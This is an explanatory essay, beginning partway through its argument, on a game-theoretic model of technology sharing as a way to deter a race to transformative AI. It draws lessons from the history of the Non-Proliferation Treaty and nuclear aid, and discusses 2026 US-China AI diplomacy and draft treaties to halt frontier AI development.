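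The leader might still share, because a race could cost it more. In the example, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing costs 4. The model's rules then give these results, with gains measured in rounds of research:

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from accepting the bargain | Leader's gain from sharing | Result |
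|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | The laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader refuses |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.2 | The leader refuses |

When the gap is 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is 3 or more, the leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its knowledge and put up with the laggard's accidents. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a trade to work.

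Surprisingly, if the penalty for losing is 1 a round instead of 4, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap, because it has less to fear from a race. If ordinary AI has little value, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any bargain. If ordinary AI is very valuable, no gap is safe, because the laggard always wants to do research and the leader always wants to keep what it knows. If accidents do enough harm, the leader will share with even a very distant laggard to stop it from causing them.

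### Why money might not work

If a leader paid a laggard not to race instead of sharing technology, the leader would keep pulling further ahead and the laggard's threat to race would weaken. Eventually the leader could stop paying without much risk. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before then, and a leader that expected it to do so would never begin to pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

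Stafford and Trager find some cases where offering either technology or money can secure restraint, and others where only money can. Technology has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

They also mention letting the laggard use a model over the internet without learning how it works. By the same logic, this would be closer to a payment than to shared knowledge, because the laggard would have nothing to fall back on if the leader cut off its access.

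### Does each side need to watch the other?

Stafford and Trager tested two versions of the model in which one side cannot check on the other. In one, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't make much use of its discoveries without giving itself away, and an accident would also expose it. If transformative AI is many rounds away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by keeping its promise and receiving the leader's knowledge.

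In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule, whatever its results. This can work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the bargain may collapse even if both sides are honest.

These results were computed for particular combinations of numbers, and they don't show that real governments could do without inspections. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating. They assume that both sides can measure a "unit" of research, and suggest that in practice the leader could instead release all its research up to a certain date.

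A more basic limit is that the leader still builds transformative AI under the bargain, after 25 rounds on average in the example, and the outcome then depends on how careful the leader is. Fewer accidents happen along the way because only one state is experimenting. Stafford and Trager also expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners, though they don't model this.

The model also assumes that shared technology is safe in the recipient's hands because the leader has already tested it. This is doubtful for AI, since a recipient can remove an AI system's safeguards or use the system in ways the developer never tested.

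Stafford and Trager end by suggesting that a donor or government could promise to help the most careful competitor if any of the others started to race unsafely. They haven't yet modelled this idea. If the others believed the promise, it might restrain them without the helper having to spend anything. The helper would then avoid the risk of speeding up a race that might not have happened, but would still need to know which competitor was most careful.

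### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States began by sharing nuclear technology on easy terms. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the United States then trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors and fuel. In 1957 governments founded the IAEA to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that recipients didn't use it for weapons. But many early deals relied mostly on the recipient's promise not to do so.

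Such a promise did not stop India from building a nuclear device. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers had no right to inspect it. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the plutonium or what Indian engineers had learned.

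By then there was a stricter bargain, a treaty that India had refused to join. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty to prevent this. Stafford and Trager describe how the countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade.

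The superpowers had to offer more, so from late 1967 they revised the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hold back those countries' economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

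Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most countries accepted because they were not too close to having one. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and it also shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside. But other governments had demanded the promise of help before they would sign, whatever American officials intended.

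After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers agreed to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons found in a 2020 study that the prospect of this help persuaded some countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Korea gave up a weapons effort under these tighter rules. In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee feared that the United States would withdraw its troops. He started a secret weapons programme, and South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976. It later built a large nuclear power industry and now exports reactors.

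The supplier could still take more away from South Korea than from India. India already had the reactor it needed and had no formal alliance to lose. South Korea would need foreign loans and reactors for years, and it also needed American troops. We can't tell whether the threat to its reactors would have been enough to restrain it without the threat to its defence.

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while about 40 are technically able to build them. Stafford and Trager credit the treaty with part of this difference and also mention the protection that nuclear-armed allies provide.

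### Does civilian nuclear aid spread weapons?

Political scientists have tried to measure whether nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely. They typically treat each country in each year as one observation, record whether the country had received aid, and check whether it later started a weapons programme or built a bomb. They then adjust for other influences, such as wealth and conflicts with neighbours.

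In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. In his account, civilian work trains scientists and lowers the cost of a bomb, so leaders who come to feel threatened are more tempted to build one. He also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

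Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, published the same year, examined a much narrower kind of help. He counted a transfer as sensitive if the supplier helped design or build a weapon, provided a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped build a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is less surprising, because making weapons-grade material is the hardest part of building a bomb.

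If most of the damage comes from sensitive help, suppliers can share power reactors fairly safely while withholding enrichment plants. But if Fuhrmann is right about ordinary cooperation, even research reactors and training carry some risk.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb between 1954 and 2000. Most countries that pursued weapons started before they had an energy programme. Miller identified five that started afterwards: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

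Miller agrees that an energy programme makes a country more technically able to build weapons, but sees two political effects that work against building them. Foreign governments watch the country more closely, so they are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on foreign fuel and equipment. South Korea fits this explanation well.

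Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which can cover training or a small research reactor, while Miller looked at energy programmes. Aid could also raise the risk of a weapons programme a lot and still leave it fairly low. Suppose a country has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and aid triples it. The chance over thirty years would rise from about 6 per cent to about 17 per cent. Aid would then be dangerous, even though about five out of six recipients would not start a programme in that time.

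Selection is the biggest problem for all these studies, because countries don't receive aid at random. A government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for reactors and training. Take 100 countries, 20 of which want nuclear weapons, and assume that aid has no effect at all:

| Group | Countries that want weapons | Countries that don't | Weapons programmes | Share that start one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
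| Receives aid | 16 | 24 | 4 | 10% |
| Receives no aid | 4 | 56 | 1 | 1.7% |

In this invented example, a quarter of the countries that want weapons start a programme, whether or not they get aid. Recipients are still six times as likely as other countries to start one, because more of them wanted weapons before they got aid.

Selection can also work the other way. If suppliers turn away the countries they suspect, recipients will look safer than if suppliers helped everyone. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons also find it easiest to join the treaty, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for wars and alliances, but they can't observe what a leader secretly wants. By most counts, fewer than 20 countries seriously pursued nuclear weapons before 2000, so reclassifying two or three of them could alter the results.

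India's history is better evidence that aid increases a country's ability to build weapons, since the plutonium for its bomb came from a donated reactor. We can't tell from the statistics whether aid also makes governments want weapons. The safest conclusion for someone deciding whether to help a country with AI is that the type of help and the supplier's continuing leverage matter more than the total amount.

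### What carries over to AI

A nuclear supplier can share power reactors without sharing a bomb because getting from one to the other is difficult. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. To make a bomb, a country must enrich uranium further or extract plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors can look for the plants that do this.

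AI has no clear equivalent of uranium enrichment, a step that a supplier can forbid while still allowing civilian use. The chips that run a hospital's software can also train a more dangerous model, and a model that finds flaws in one company's network can help someone attack another. A supplier could forbid very large training runs, which might be the closest equivalent, and allow everything else. Checks on how customers use their chips would then take the place of nuclear inspections, but they are less reliable, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs.

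An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear weapons and large language models are usefully similar because both require finite physical inputs, but it advises governments to concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour rather than try to lock down AI development. Chips resemble reactor fuel in that they wear out and become outdated, so a customer that wants to keep up needs new ones every few years, and the supplier keeps some leverage. Model weights are more like the plutonium in India, since the supplier can't get them back.

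The recipient also has to want what the supplier is offering. The United States already lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, without asking for restraint in return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few orders because China was building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese companies don't want these chips, Washington would have to offer better ones, which would be more useful for racing.

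Gibbons, who studied why countries joined the nuclear treaty, is wary of comparing AI with nuclear technology. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) identifies three parts of the comparison that need more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In February 2025, for example, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

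Gibbons thinks the analogy with nuclear command and control rightly draws attention to how much power a few individuals hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear launch kills directly within about half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nobody releases a nuclear weapon to the public for anyone to use and improve.

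Private control of AI weakens the case for copying the nuclear treaty. The treaty's members were governments that controlled their own reactors and could say what they would do with them. A government that promised not to build dangerous AI would also have to control its companies and anyone who had downloaded a capable model. The United States, as the leader in AI, would have a similar problem because it would be promising to share technology that belongs to private companies.

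### How close are the United States and China to a bargain?

The United States and China have agreed to talk, but neither has offered technology in return for restraint. At their September summit in Washington, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures don't restrain AI development and have no enforcement or verification. It compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings.

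Trump ruled out a trade the day after the summit, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported.

Trump sounded more open after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate safety regulations that wouldn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. He gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement didn't appear in any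 written statement after the talks. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In the same week, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, to prevent the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The United States was thus sharing technology with friendly countries that are far behind while trying to keep it from China, its only close competitor.

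Stafford and Trager's model offers one explanation for the deadlock. Trump says the United States is leading by a lot, and in the model a leader that far ahead sees no reason to share. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A laggard that believes this won't give up the race. The model assumes that both sides know the size of the gap, but real governments can each misjudge it in their own favour. A bargain may then fail at a gap where the model predicts it should work. Joint tests of both countries' AI models might bring their estimates closer together.

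Other governments are asking for something more like the nuclear system. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for common standards, reports of serious incidents, and a possible UN body to verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the proposed body to the IAEA and notes that the United States and China did not sign. The countries that signed have little frontier AI to give up, so they can't offer the leading AI countries much restraint in exchange. Some could offer other things, such as inspectors or cooperation on chip exports.

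### Draft agreements to halt frontier work

Some researchers have drafted agreements under which the leading countries would stop as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

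| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes checks harder | Banned |

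The limit on chips outside monitored facilities would make large secret training runs slow. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The ban would also cover models similar to some that already exist elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and used about four times the permitted amount of training computation.

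Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as members of the nuclear treaty can expect help with reactors. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions against countries that still refuse. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The United States and China therefore have a reason to offer other countries benefits for joining, even though those countries are far behind today.

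This bargain is fairer than the nuclear one because the leaders would accept the same limits as everyone else. But the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council and would decide whether to admit others. The countries that objected to a two-tier nuclear treaty would probably object to this too. The United States would also give up its lead, which Trump has said he won't do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

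Members would also want to know how the restrictions might end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none included conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what must be true before AI development can safely continue. A country could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances.

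The notice period for leaving an AI agreement is hard to set. Finke suggests four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The nuclear treaty requires three months, and a country that leaves it still has to make or acquire material for a bomb. A country leaving an AI agreement might already have the chips and staff it needed, and the help it had received as a member would strengthen its new programme. Stafford and Trager rely on members' ability to start such a programme to make the leader keep its side of the bargain, but this also means that a more generous bargain would be more dangerous if it collapsed.
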